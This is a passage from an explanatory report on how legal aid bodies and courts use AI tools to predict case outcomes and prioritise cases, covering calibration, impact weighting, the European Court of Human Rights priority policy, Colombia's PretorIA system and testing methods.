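#### The facts came from the judgment

Most studies take the facts from the judgment, because researchers can rarely get the documents that existed before it. A judge who has decided against an employee will usually explain the facts in a way that supports that result. Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, also gave their models the Saudi commercial court's reasons. This tests whether a model can work out a decision by reading the reasons for it, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to sue, because the court hasn't given any reasons yet.

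To measure the problem, Watson and colleagues used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier that used only those phrases, 4% of the total, scored 0.56, which was better than the human specialists. But when the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the classifier, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616.

This suggests that the remaining text is still useful for prediction, but it may still contain hints, since the summaries contain the facts that a judge chose to mention. The list of phrases was also imperfect. Two reviewers agreed on only 73% of a sample, and one listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name of a claim for unpaid wages.

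The best remedy is to use the file as it stood on the day of the funding decision. A body with its own closed files can do this. Burford Capital, a large litigation funder, was testing AI on its closed cases in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government. If the tool uses a language model, the test cases should also have ended after the model's training cutoff, because otherwise the model may repeat a judgment it has memorised.

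#### One outcome is much more common

If 80% of appeals to a tribunal fail, a program that always answers "fail" is 80% accurate but useless. Every accuracy figure therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. A more demanding comparison is with predictions based on simple patterns people already know. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices came from predicting the court's usual ideological split. They predicted that split too often, particularly in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

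An average can also hide poor results for plaintiffs with winning cases. The model in the US civil study was right 77% of the time when it predicted a win for the plaintiff, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. A legal aid body that funded only predicted wins would turn away many people who could have won.

#### Later cases differ from earlier ones

Courts change their practice even when the written law stays the same. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) report in *Gender Bias in LLMs* that Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 but 64.5% in 2024. A model trained on the 2012 cases would overestimate a mother's chance of sole custody in 2024 by about 22 percentage points. Czech law stopped distinguishing sole custody from shared care in January 2026, so the model would now predict an outcome that no longer exists in that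 form.

Testers can miss this if they pick the test cases at random, because the tool will have trained on cases from the same years. They should train it on older cases and test it on newer ones.

### Refused cases have no outcomes

Suppose a charity gets 1,000 applications, takes on 400, settles 250 of them and fights 150 to judgment. Only those 150 have a court ruling on who should win, and they are unusual because the charity has turned down the cases it thought weak and the parties have probably settled many of those where the result was obvious.

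Refused cases can never be used to correct the model, because nobody learns whether they could have won. Suppose the charity's caseworkers wrongly believe that tenants without written proof of their complaint always lose, so they refuse all of them. The data will contain no such tenant who won. If the model then gives the next one a low score, she will be refused too.

A model can also overestimate a tenant's chances. If caseworkers accept tenants without written proof only when a neighbour can give excellent evidence, those few tenants may win 75% of their cases. A model trained on these cases with no information about the neighbours will give every tenant without written proof a 75% chance.

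One remedy is to use court records or a phone call to find out what happened to the people the charity refused. This helps, but a tenant who lost on her own might have won with a lawyer. A better test is to fund some cases chosen at random from just below the threshold. Twenty a year would be a start, but if ten won, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the charity would need to combine results from several years. A public body that is legally required to refuse such cases can instead ask a second assessor who has not seen the tool's estimate to review a sample.

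Settlements are also hard to classify. Lera and colleagues had to count a case as a loss if the parties settled but the court record showed only a dismissal. A tenant who dropped her claim in exchange for a boiler repair would then count as having lost. Counting every settlement as a success would not work for English legal aid either, because the assessor must ignore the chance of a settlement when estimating prospects. A body has to define success before it collects any data, and its definition should match the one in its criteria.

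### Calibration and the Brier score

If a tool is well calibrated, about 60% of the cases it gives a 60% chance will succeed, and the same will hold at 30% or 80%. Calibration is separate from ranking, the ability to put stronger cases above weaker ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a study of forecasts in biology, scores the two separately. A tool that gives 90% to cases that actually have a 60% chance, and 70% to those that have a 40% chance, ranks them perfectly. It would work well for deciding which file to read first but badly for applying a 50% threshold, because the cases with a 40% chance would pass.

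Suppose a legal aid body wants to fund people who are more likely to win than lose, so it funds cases with at least a 50% chance of success. Its AI tool gives 200 cases a 60% chance, so the body funds them and expects 120 to succeed, but only 96 (48%) do. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if the real chance were 60%, a result this low would happen less than once in 1,000 times. By relying on the tool's estimates, the body applied its threshold wrongly to this group.

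With 200 cases, the true rate could be between about 41% and 55%, so the body can be sure that 60% was too high, but not that the cases belong below the line.

The Brier score measures the error in a set of forecasts:

Brier score = the average of (stated chance − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. In the example, each of the 96 successes adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and each of the 104 failures adds (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The average is 0.264. Giving every case a 50% chance would score 0.25, so the tool did worse on this group than uninformed guessing. An estimate of 48% would have scored just under 0.25.

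The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell strong cases from weak ones. A tool that gave every applicant the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A model's score should therefore be compared with the score from always predicting the average rate. Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on individual justices' votes, which he compares with 0.35 for predicting with complete certainty that every vote would be to reverse. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual rate, would have scored 0.23, so the model beat this forecast by a much smaller margin.

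He also reports that its predicted chances differed from the actual results by about six percentage points on average. That is good calibration for the field, but an error of that size is still enough to put a case with a 47% chance of success above a 50% threshold.

### How recalibration moves cases across the line

Recalibration corrects the stated chances by using past results. The table extends the example to 800 funded cases.

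| Tool's estimate | Cases funded | Succeeded | Success rate | Passes a 50% threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 136 | 68% | Yes |
| 70% | 200 | 114 | 57% | Yes |
| 60% | 200 | 96 | 48% | No |
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% | No |

The simplest correction is to replace each estimate with the success rate in its row. For estimates between the rows, a statistician can fit a curve. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, uses a curve with two settings, one that moves all the estimates up or down and one that stretches or squeezes them. A common version works on the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance:

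new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

For this table, a = 0.85 and b = −0.42 fit well. An estimate of 60% has log-odds of 0.405, and 0.85 × 0.405 − 0.42 is about −0.075, which converts back to a corrected chance of 48%. The tool has to estimate a case's chance at about 62% before the corrected chance reaches 50%.

As long as a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, but new applicants with estimates between 50% and 62% would now fail. A case that moves from 70% to 57% drops a band in the English system, and that drop would be enough for the earlier £30,000 claim to be refused.

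Before the body uses a correction to move anyone across the threshold, it should check whether each group combines types of case with different success rates. Suppose the 200 cases in the 60% row were 100 disrepair claims, of which 66 succeeded, and 100 deposit claims, of which 30 did. If the body corrected them all to 48%, it would refuse tenants with disrepair claims, even though about two-thirds of those claims succeed. It could avoid this by correcting the two types separately, if there are enough cases of each.

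The body should also fit the curve on one set of cases and test it on another, since the curve will look more accurate than it is on the cases used to fit it. *LProp* does this, using 103 to 123 examples for fitting.

The body refused cases that the tool put below 50%, so it has no results for them. The curve would turn an estimate of 40% into 32%, but that is a guess. Once the body raises its threshold, it will also stop getting results for cases between 50% and 62%, unless it keeps funding a sample of them.

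Recalibration does not determine where the threshold should be. In the two lower rows, 176 of the 400 people won. A charity that was happy with those results could keep the corrected estimates and lower its threshold to 40%, which it had in effect been applying already. A legal aid body cannot do this if its threshold is set in legislation.

### How to present the estimate

A single percentage is easy to test against outcomes, but it looks more precise than it is. A caseworker may treat 51% and 49% differently because they fall on either side of a cutoff, although no tool can tell them apart. A band such as "50% to 60%" reduces this problem, but it hides whether a case is in the middle of the band or close to the next one.

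The most helpful estimate is usually a range with reasons. For example, the tool might report, "The tenant has a 45% to 60% chance of winning. Similar tenants have usually won when the landlord had written notice. This landlord denies getting the text. A phone record showing delivery would raise the estimate." The caseworker then knows that the case is borderline and can ask for the phone record. The tool should still record a single percentage in the background, because nobody can check its calibration without one.

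The range should reflect how much evidence supports it. If 11 of 20 similar cases succeeded, the success rate is 55%, but the true rate could be from about 34% to 74%. With 110 of 200, the range narrows to about 48% to 62%. Even the narrower range describes only the average for similar cases, and this tenant's case may differ from them in some way that the file doesn't show.

The reasons given for an estimate also need checking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach the right result through invalid reasoning. The risk is greater if one program calculates the percentage and a language model then writes the explanation, because the explanation may be unrelated to the calculation. A developer can test this by removing the fact that the explanation relies on and running the forecast again. If the explanation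 emphasizes the landlord's written notice but the estimate stays at 55% without it, the explanation is wrong.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites a warning that conveying uncertainty to reviewers as a set of possible outcomes does not automatically improve their decisions. A body should test this way of presenting predictions with its own caseworkers before adopting it.

### When the tool should decline to estimate

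A forecast based on past cases is of little use when there are no similar cases, as with new legislation or when the client wants the court to decide a point for the first time. Disputed testimony also makes a case hard to forecast. If a tenant says she phoned the agent three times and the agent says she never called, the result depends on whom the judge believes, and nobody can tell from the file how either will come across in court.

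The tool should then return "no estimate" with the reason, rather than 50%, which would mean that half of such cases succeed. The "borderline" band in the English rules serves the same purpose.

Simple rules can catch many of these cases without relying on the tool's own confidence. The tool could decline to answer when there are fewer than 30 similar past cases, when the relevant law has changed since the last of them, or when a caseworker has marked a key fact as disputed. Some statistical methods also guarantee a maximum error rate for the cases the tool does answer. According to *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, one such method depends on new cases being statistically interchangeable with old ones, so its guarantee would fail after a change in the law.

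*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines UK law using examples from consumer credit and reoffending, concludes that showing a doubtful estimate with a warning is legally preferable to withholding it. The person making the decision keeps all the information and has a reason to think harder. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions, or whether people would override the tool more often for some groups than for others.

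Whether the tool should show an uncertain estimate probably depends on why it is uncertain. If it has 20 similar cases, a wide range with a warning is useful to the caseworker. If it has none, any number is invented and may influence the caseworker despite a warning. Either way, a person still has to assess the case before any deadline passes.

### Does prediction freeze the law?

Critics of prediction object that a model trained on past decisions will repeat their injustices. If courts or caseworkers treated a group unfairly for years, the data will show that its members usually lose. Giving a language model similar past cases can have the same effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this with borderline refund, warranty and other claims. When the past cases were nearly identical to the new one, their recorded decisions moved one model's answers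 towards the same result by tens of percentage points, so a wrong refusal on file could lead to more wrong refusals.

Bias can also come from the model itself. Harašta and colleagues asked GPT-5 nano, a small model, how a divorced couple should divide their time with their children if one parent had repeatedly been violent to the other. On average, it gave a violent father called Adam about 2% of the children's time and a violent mother called Eve about 22%. When the researchers replaced the names with "Parent1" and "Parent2", the first parent got more time than the second. The answers varied a lot between runs, and the results are preliminary. Any organisation can run the same test by changing the names in its own files.

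The other part of the objection is that accurate forecasts discourage the cases that change the law. Stiglitz uses the example of *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated schools were unconstitutional. An 1896 decision had allowed segregation, and even Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer who led the challenge, doubted that a majority would overturn it. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted defeat. If funders had relied on that prediction, the court might not have had the chance to overturn the 1896 decision.

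Stiglitz replies that Marshall's side had doubts and went ahead anyway. Lawyers have always made forecasts, and he expects heavy reliance on prediction to slow the flow of such cases rather than stop it. If prediction gives both sides a realistic idea of the result, they can also settle routine disputes sooner and leave courts more time for difficult ones. Without a tool, a body relies on a lawyer's estimate, which may be no fairer and, judging by the English forecasts that Barlow cites, can be badly calibrated. A body can at least measure a tool's bias and correct it.

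These replies are stronger for the legal system as a whole than for people without money. A low estimate may end the case of a tenant who depends on legal aid, while a company that expects to lose can still pay to fight. Lera and colleagues add that forecasts work best in routine cases, where companies that sue often face people without lawyers, so prediction may help the side that already has the advantage. One proposed response is to give both sides the same tools.

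A funding body can also keep the estimate separate from the importance of the case to others, and reserve part of its budget for cases that challenge existing law. Where legislation sets the threshold, it is even more important that the tool gives no estimate on new points of law. In England, a test case with borderline prospects can be funded if it has significant wider public interest, but one with poor prospects cannot. If a tool gives a borderline test case a 30% chance because similar claims have always failed, and the caseworker accepts that figure, the case will be refused however many people it would help.

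## Scoring impact and ordering cases

A forecast covers only a case's chance of winning. A body that cannot take every case also has to compare how much each one matters. People who agree that "impact" should count often mean different things by it. They may mean the harm the applicant faces, how soon that harm will happen, how many people the case affects, how it could change the law, or how much difference help would make.

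### What "impact" can mean

Suppose a housing charity has time for one of two cases. In one, a mother faces an eviction hearing in 12 days. In the other, a letting agent has charged 800 tenants a £90 fee that may be unlawful.

| Meaning of impact | Eviction | £90 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person | She and her two children lose their home | Each tenant loses £90 |
| Urgency | 12 days | Years before the time limit |
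| Reach (number of people affected) | Three | 800 |
| Effect on the law | None, as the rules are settled | Could decide whether such fees are lawful |
| Difference help would make | Large if she has a defence she doesn't know about | Large, because few people would sue alone over £90 |

The eviction case scores higher on harm and urgency, while the fee case scores higher on reach and effect on the law. A single impact grade would hide this difference, so each meaning of impact needs its own criterion.

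Urgency affects when someone must act more than whether the case deserves help. A tenant with a trivial dispute and a deadline tomorrow may need only a ten-minute letter. If urgency adds points to a total, her case could displace a far more serious one with a later hearing. It is usually better to leave deadlines out of the impact score and use them to set the date by which a person reads the file.

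Reach and effect on the law are also easy to confuse. A settlement with the agent could refund all 800 tenants without creating a precedent, while a ruling on one tenant's appeal could bind the lower courts and help an unknown number of people. A tool can count the files that name the same agent, but not the tenants who never applied, so its reach scores will be higher for problems among people who already know about the charity.

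### How the European Court of Human Rights orders its cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2009 it stopped relying mainly on the order in which cases arrived and adopted seven priority classes. *The Court's Priority Policy* sets out these classes as amended in 2017. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each class mainly measures.

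| Class | Cases | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| I | Urgent cases, such as a risk to life or health, or a child's well-being at stake | Urgency and harm |
| II | Cases that could affect the whole Convention system or raise an important question of general interest | Reach and effect on the law |
| III | Complaints about core rights, such as the ban on torture, with a direct threat to physical integrity and dignity | Harm |
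| IV | Other complaints that may be well founded | Merit |
| V | Issues the Court has already settled in a leading judgment | Merit, with little effect on the law |
| VI | Cases with a problem of admissibility | Merit |
| VII | Clearly inadmissible cases | Merit |

Since the 2017 amendment, class I has also included people detained as a direct result of the violation they allege. ECHR Blog's *The Court’s New Priority Policy* (2010) describes a rule that lets judges bring a particular case forward even if the criteria would not.

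The Court uses simplified procedures to deal quickly with the bottom three classes, so cases built up in class IV. By March 2021 that class held 17,800 cases, which took five to six years on average. In *A Court that matters/Une Cour qui compte* (2021), the Court announced that it would mark the important ones as "impact" cases and move them to a new class, IV-High. It had marked about 650, fewer than 4% of the class IV cases.

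A case can qualify if it might change or clarify law or practice, if it touches on moral or social issues, or if it raises an emerging or otherwise significant human rights issue. Once a case meets one of these criteria, the Court may also consider whether it has had significant media coverage or is politically sensitive. Agence Europe's *Robert Spano wants European Court of Human Rights to matter* gives examples from January 2022, including covert surveillance of journalists and the right to a healthy environment.

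These criteria are much looser than the original seven classes. Almost any human rights case touches on a moral or social issue, so the wording leaves most of the choice to whoever applies it. Two weeks after publishing the strategy, the Court refused priority to a group of academics whose cases against Turkey had been waiting since 2017. Strasbourg Observers (2021) analysed the definition and argued that the refusal left it unclear what the strategy meant and when the Court would apply it. Media coverage is a particularly risky criterion to give an AI tool, because news articles are easy to count and people with good connections get more coverage.

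The strategy seems to have sped up the marked cases. Law Society Gazette's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026) quotes the Court's president as saying that the average time for impact cases had fallen from 64 months to 28, with a target of 18. ECHR Blog (2026) gives the starting figure as 68. The total number of pending cases also fell by 11% in 2025, to 53,450, which the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026) calls the lowest for 20 years. None of these figures measures how long the unmarked class IV cases now wait, and the applicants in those cases are the ones the change would harm if it harmed anyone.

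### Weighted scores and their hidden choices

Many organisations prefer a single number to classes. They score each case on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

Impact score = (weight for severity × severity) + (weight for reach × reach)

Suppose case A scores 9 out of 10 for severity and 2 for reach, while case B scores 4 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for severity and 0.3 for reach, A leads 6.9 to 5.2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B leads 6.4 to 4.8, even though the facts of both cases haven't changed.

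The top-ranked case changes when the weight for severity crosses 6/11, or about 0.55. Two trustees could agree that severity matters "a bit more" than reach, but choose severity weights of 0.52 and 0.6 and put different cases first.

The scales used to score each factor matter as much as the weights, though they are less visible. For example, one case might score 9 for severity and affect 10 people, while another scores 4 and affects 1,000. The weights are 0.6 for severity and 0.4 for reach. If reach earns one point per 100 people, the second case ranks first, by 6.4 to 5.4. If reach earns three points for every tenfold increase, so that 10 people score 3 and 1,000 score 9, the first case ranks first, by 6.6 to 6.0. The form's designer may have chosen a scale without realising that it could change the order of the cases.

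The weights can also fail to have their intended effect because of how staff use the scale. If caseworkers rate nearly every case between 7 and 9 for severity but use the full range from 1 to 10 for reach, severity can change the total by at most 1.4 points at a weight of 0.7. Reach can change it by 2.7 points at a weight of 0.3, so reach will mostly determine the ranking even though the policy gives it less than half the weight of severity. Short descriptions of each score, such as "9: likely to lose the home within a month", help prevent this.

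Overlapping criteria have a similar effect. If a form gives equal weight to risk of homelessness, vulnerability, urgency and reach, an eviction may score highly on the first three for largely the same reason.

Adding the scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.4 for severity and 0.6 for reach, a case about a person in mortal danger (severity 10, reach 1) scores 4.6. It ranks below a case about a moderate nuisance that affects a whole estate (severity 3, reach 6), which scores 4.8. Few trustees would accept that ranking if they compared the two cases.

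### Thresholds and priority classes

Minimum thresholds and priority classes limit these trade-offs. Suppose a third case, C, scores 6 for severity and 6 for reach, and the charity can take two of the three.

| Rule | First | Second | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.7 for severity and 0.3 for reach | A | C | B |
| Weights of 0.4 for severity and 0.6 for reach | B | C | A |
| At least 5 on both criteria | C | None | A and B |
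| Severity of 8 or more first, then reach of 7 or more, then the rest | A | B | C |

All four rules are defensible, and each gives a different result. C does fairly well on both criteria, so it gets a place under either set of weights but not under the priority classes.

A minimum threshold is easy to explain and check, and it prevents a very high score on one criterion from hiding a very low score on another. But a threshold of 5 treats a 4 and a 5 as completely different, though two caseworkers could easily give those scores to the same file. A threshold that guarantees help, such as "always take a case with a severity of 9 or more", is safer than one that excludes people, because wrongful refusals are harder to discover and correct.

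Priority classes are useful when it would be wrong to trade one kind of case off against another. No number of cases about £90 fees should delay a case about a risk to life, and a class system guarantees this without anyone choosing a weight. The drawback is that cases in a lower class can wait indefinitely if the higher classes keep filling up. A charity with 100 hours a week could reserve 15 of them for its lowest class, or move a case up a class after it has waited six months.

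A charity could also combine these methods. It could put cases involving danger or an imminent loss of liberty or home in the first class, and use weights only to order cases within each class. It could then run the ranking with several plausible sets of weights. Cases that get a place every time need little discussion, so staff can focus on those that get a place under some sets of weights but not others.

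### Who should set the weights

The weights reflect what the organisation values, so the people accountable for its budget should set them. These are the trustees in a charity, or ministers or the legal aid board, acting within the legislation, in a public legal aid scheme. Caseworkers can advise on whether the scales make sense, and past clients can explain harms that lawyers tend to underrate, such as a child having to change schools.

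The supplier should not set the weights, even as a default, because a busy customer will probably keep it. A developer also should not set them by calculating which weights best reproduce past decisions. That calculation is useful for showing trustees how their staff have been making decisions, but scoring cases with the resulting weights would preserve any habit the trustees would want to change.

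Trustees show their priorities better by choosing between cases than by naming a number. They can be given 20 pairs of closed files with the names removed and asked which case in each pair they would take. If they choose the more severe case in 17 pairs, including several where the other case had much greater reach, a weight of 0.4 for severity is clearly wrong. They should then see the ranking their chosen weights produce before approving it.

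The charity should also publish the weights. Applicants can guess most of the criteria from the questions anyway, and a secret formula is much harder to challenge.

### Need and benefit

Severity and urgency measure how badly things may go for someone without help (need), but not how much difference help would make (benefit). The table shows the chances that three tenants facing eviction will keep their homes.

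| Tenant | Without a lawyer | With a lawyer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has clear evidence and explains it well | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Has a good defence but doesn't know it | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Has almost no defence | 3% | 5% | 2 points |

Ranking tenants by their chance of winning with a lawyer would put the first tenant at the top, while ranking them by their risk of losing without help would put the third there. The second tenant would gain most from a lawyer, but neither ranking puts her first. If each case takes 20 hours, 400 hours of work would save about seven homes among tenants like her, one among tenants like the first, and probably none among tenants like the third.

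The value of a gain also depends on what is at stake. Five points in an asylum appeal may matter more than 35 points in a dispute about a £200 deposit. The amount of help matters too. A half-hour phone call might raise the first tenant's chance from 75% to 79%, in which case the other 19½ hours would add only one point.

If a tool that ranks cases by benefit counts only whether a tenant keeps her home, it will miss other help a lawyer can give, such as negotiating six more weeks for a tenant who has to move. It may also predict that people who don't speak English will gain less from representation, if past clients gained less only because the charity had no interpreters. The charity would then help fewer of them instead of hiring an interpreter.

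The greatest difficulty in scoring impact is that nobody can observe how the same person's case would end both with and without a lawyer. Comparing past clients who had lawyers with those who did not has the same flaw as the Insight study, because lawyers often choose stronger cases, which might have won anyway.

#### The Harvard triage scores

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School is trying to directly estimate the benefit of intervening. Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores* explains that the risk scores many professionals use predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. A triage score would predict what happens both with and without the intervention. For bail, it could compare a defendant's chance of committing another crime if released without bail with his chance of losing his job while waiting to post bail.

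The lab and a team led by Kosuke Imai, a professor of government and statistics, plan to develop the statistical method, build a scoring system for each setting, check its accuracy and then run randomised trials. Philadelphia Legal Assistance, which cannot help everyone who asks, will test whether the scores can identify child custody cases that clients are likely to win only with one-to-one help. In Norfolk, Virginia, the local prosecutor's office will test the scores on decisions about whether to offer a plea bargain or go to trial.

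Random assignment avoids comparing unlike clients. If 200 people qualify for 100 places, a lottery creates two groups that differ only by chance, so the difference in their results is a fair estimate of what the help achieved. A lottery is easier to defend when the organisation would have to turn half of them away anyway, though the organisation should still take anyone in immediate danger.

A trial also needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%, a charity would need about 390 people in each group. A triage score requires evidence about which clients gain more than others. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gains of two equally common types of client takes about four times as many people. A single charity is unlikely to enroll that many, so several would have to pool their results.

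The project received start-up funding in 2025, and its published description includes plans but no results. Until trials produce results, a caseworker's estimate of how much a client would benefit from help is a guess. It is still worth recording, because asking what would happen to a client without help can help caseworkers notice people whom scores for prospects and need would both miss.

### PretorIA at Colombia's Constitutional Court

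Colombia's Constitutional Court faces an extreme version of the same choice, and its software, PretorIA, does not score or rank cases. A *tutela* is a claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to a judge to protect a fundamental right, and the judge has ten days to decide it. Every decision then goes to the Constitutional Court, which may review it.

Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, a report by the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, describe how Colombia's Constitutional Court chooses which human rights cases (tutelas) to review. The Court received 620,242 case files in 2019, about 12,000 a week, and issued 404 judgments on tutelas that year, some of them covering several files. Law students working for the justices summarise files that look important. Each month two justices, chosen by lot, select cases from these files and from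 those that citizens have asked them to consider. If they leave a case out, another justice or one of several public officials has 15 days to ask them to reconsider.

The Court's written criteria cover several meanings of impact. Some concern the law, such as a new subject or a possible breach of precedent, and others concern the person, such as the urgency of protecting a right. A supplementary group includes fighting corruption and preventing serious harm to public assets. The Court adopted the current rules in 2015 after one of its justices was accused of taking bribes to influence case selection. The rules do not assign weights to the criteria, and the justices do not have to explain each choice, though they publish the criteria that each selected case met.

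#### How PretorIA departed from Prometea

PretorIA grew out of Prometea, a system the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires has used since 2017. Prometea compares a new file with earlier ones, finds what prosecutors proposed in similar cases, and can draft an opinion for a prosecutor to sign. Its developers at the University of Buenos Aires tried it on Colombian tutelas between November 2018 and January 2019. They later advertised that it had picked 32 priority cases from 2,016 decisions in under two minutes, a job they said would take a person 96 working days.

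At that rate, a person working an eight-hour day spends about 23 minutes on each decision. Reading 12,000 a week would take about 114 full-time staff, so it is easy to see why a tool that made the selection itself would appeal. But the claim is about speed, and it does not establish that the justices would have chosen the same 32 cases.

The Court took a different course when the same developers began building PretorIA in late 2019. Its staff defined the categories that mattered to them, starting with cases about the right to health. The version that Saavedra and Upegui describe used rules written by people, not machine learning, to look for particular words, sentence patterns and combinations of them. The software then labelled each decision with the categories it found.

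Staff could view a summary sheet for each decision, which listed its category labels but gave no written account of the case. They could also search for decisions by category or keyword and produce statistics on recurring problems. The Court abandoned Prometea's predictive function. It had no plans to reduce the number of law students.

With this design, the software doesn't need weights, because two justices decide each month whether a new legal question matters more than a sick child. The drawback is that the justices' own weights remain unwritten and may change when the next two take over.

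#### How the Court measured its performance

The Court's team labelled about 2,500 decisions by hand and compared their labels with PretorIA's. If the labels differed too often for a category, the team could rewrite that category's rules or drop the category. The team expected to repeat this check regularly while using this method, because the categories would change with the Court's needs. Saavedra and Upegui do not give a success rate.

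Agreement on labels is a sensible test of a search tool, but it doesn't measure how the tool affects which cases are selected. Suppose 120 of the 12,000 files in a week raise a new legal question and PretorIA labels 90% of those 120 correctly. Staff who open only the search results will never see the other 12, as if a ranking had put them at the bottom. A court can check for missed files by having someone read a random sample of the files that no search returned.

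#### How the Court uses PretorIA now

PretorIA was processing about 4,500 cases a day in March, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026). The paper calls the system a "trained search engine" that helps staff find important cases, and reports that people still review each case individually and make the selection.

Other statements about its role conflict with this. The Blavatnik School also writes that the Court uses Prometea to flag urgent tutelas and has cut the time for selecting them from 96 days to two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui trace that figure to the early trial of Prometea and say the developers' website later attached it to PretorIA. In Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026), the dean of the law school that led the project in Colombia says PretorIA makes the selection according to the judge's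 criteria but does not replace the judge's decision. Saavedra and Upegui's account is more reliable on what the Court originally built, because they interviewed its technical team and examined each function. But a citizen who wants to know whether software rejected her case would get different answers from different sources.

The number of tutelas has more than doubled, from about 2,400 a day in 2019 to 5,600 in August 2026. In Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026), the Court's president estimates that clearing the backlog will take until 2028. The backlog might have been larger without PretorIA. In 2021, Saavedra and Upegui suggested testing this by timing the law students' summaries with and without the software, but none of the later accounts reports such a comparison.

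## Testing the tool and monitoring it in use

No published study compares work with and without PretorIA, and most legal AI tools have no public test of any kind. A body that adopts one will therefore usually have to test it itself. A sensible order is to try the tool on closed files that experts have assessed, then run it beside normal work without showing anyone its output, and only then let caseworkers see its recommendations.

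### How many justice tools have a public test

Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system and looked for public evidence about each one. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, commissioned the review. Only seven of the tools had a public evaluation. Another, a housing advice chatbot, was in a randomised trial due to report in spring 2027. The 38 tools without public results included most of the 27 already in live use.

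Some of the 38 may have had private tests, since Sargeant counted only evaluations that the public can read. The seven public evaluations are not all independent. Government bodies assessed government tools in three, and a supplier paid for a fourth.

The 48 UK studies she found mostly measured speed and performance on narrow tasks, and 26 did not look at results for users. None followed people whose cases an AI tool had helped to sort, advise on or decide. A legal aid body therefore has no UK figure for wrongful refusals to compare its own with. Many studies also tested specialised legal models, while UK bodies mostly use general-purpose commercial ones, so a published score may be for a different kind of tool from the one a body is offered.

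Sargeant reports the fairness figures from two survey experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues. Participants read about an appeal to the tribunal that hears benefit disputes. Some read a version in which AI summarised the case papers or the hearing for the judge.

| AI's task | Participants | Agreed the process ensured fairness, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the case papers | 1,186 | 57.9% | 21.7% |
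| Summarising the hearing | 1,242 | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Participants often saw the tools as shortcuts that didn't fit a judge's role, and some saw them as a threat to dignity. These drops are large for a tool that doesn't make the decision. However, the two groups that read about a process without AI also differed greatly from each other (57.9% and 23.3%), so the answers depend heavily on how the researchers described the process. Nobody in the experiments had a case at stake or had to weigh the use of AI against a year's wait for a hearing. A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk and those informed by an AI one.

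Sargeant recommends quick, repeated tests for low-stakes internal tools, but calls for independent evaluation in advance when AI directly affects someone's rights or the outcome of their case. A tool that recommends refusing legal help is clearly in the second group.

### Drawing the reference set

The reference set should come from the body's closed files, each as it stood on the day of the decision, and include both refused and accepted cases. A random sample may contain only two or three domestic violence cases, so staff should group the files by type of problem and draw a minimum number from each type.

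They should also include hard cases. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) spread 500 queries across areas of law and levels of complexity, which it measured by the length of the facts. For applications, the number of criteria in doubt is a better measure than length, because three lines from a frightened tenant can be harder to assess than a ten-page application.

Developers can use half of the files to improve the tool's instructions, but they should not see the other half until the final test. Otherwise they will gradually fit the instructions to the test.

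Two experts then assess every file without seeing each other's answers, the original decision or the tool's output. They should assess each criterion separately before giving an overall result. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal reviewers' agreement about whether answers were correct improved by 11% when they marked small points one by one instead of grading whole answers. Their agreement about relevance stayed low, so splitting up a question helps less when the question is subjective.

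### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts assess 200 files.

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Expert A refuses | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

They agree on 170 files, or 85%. But two people who accepted files at random would also agree quite often. Expert A accepts 60% of files and Expert B accepts 65%, so by chance they would both accept 39% (0.60 × 0.65) and both refuse 14% (0.40 × 0.35), which makes 53% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

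kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

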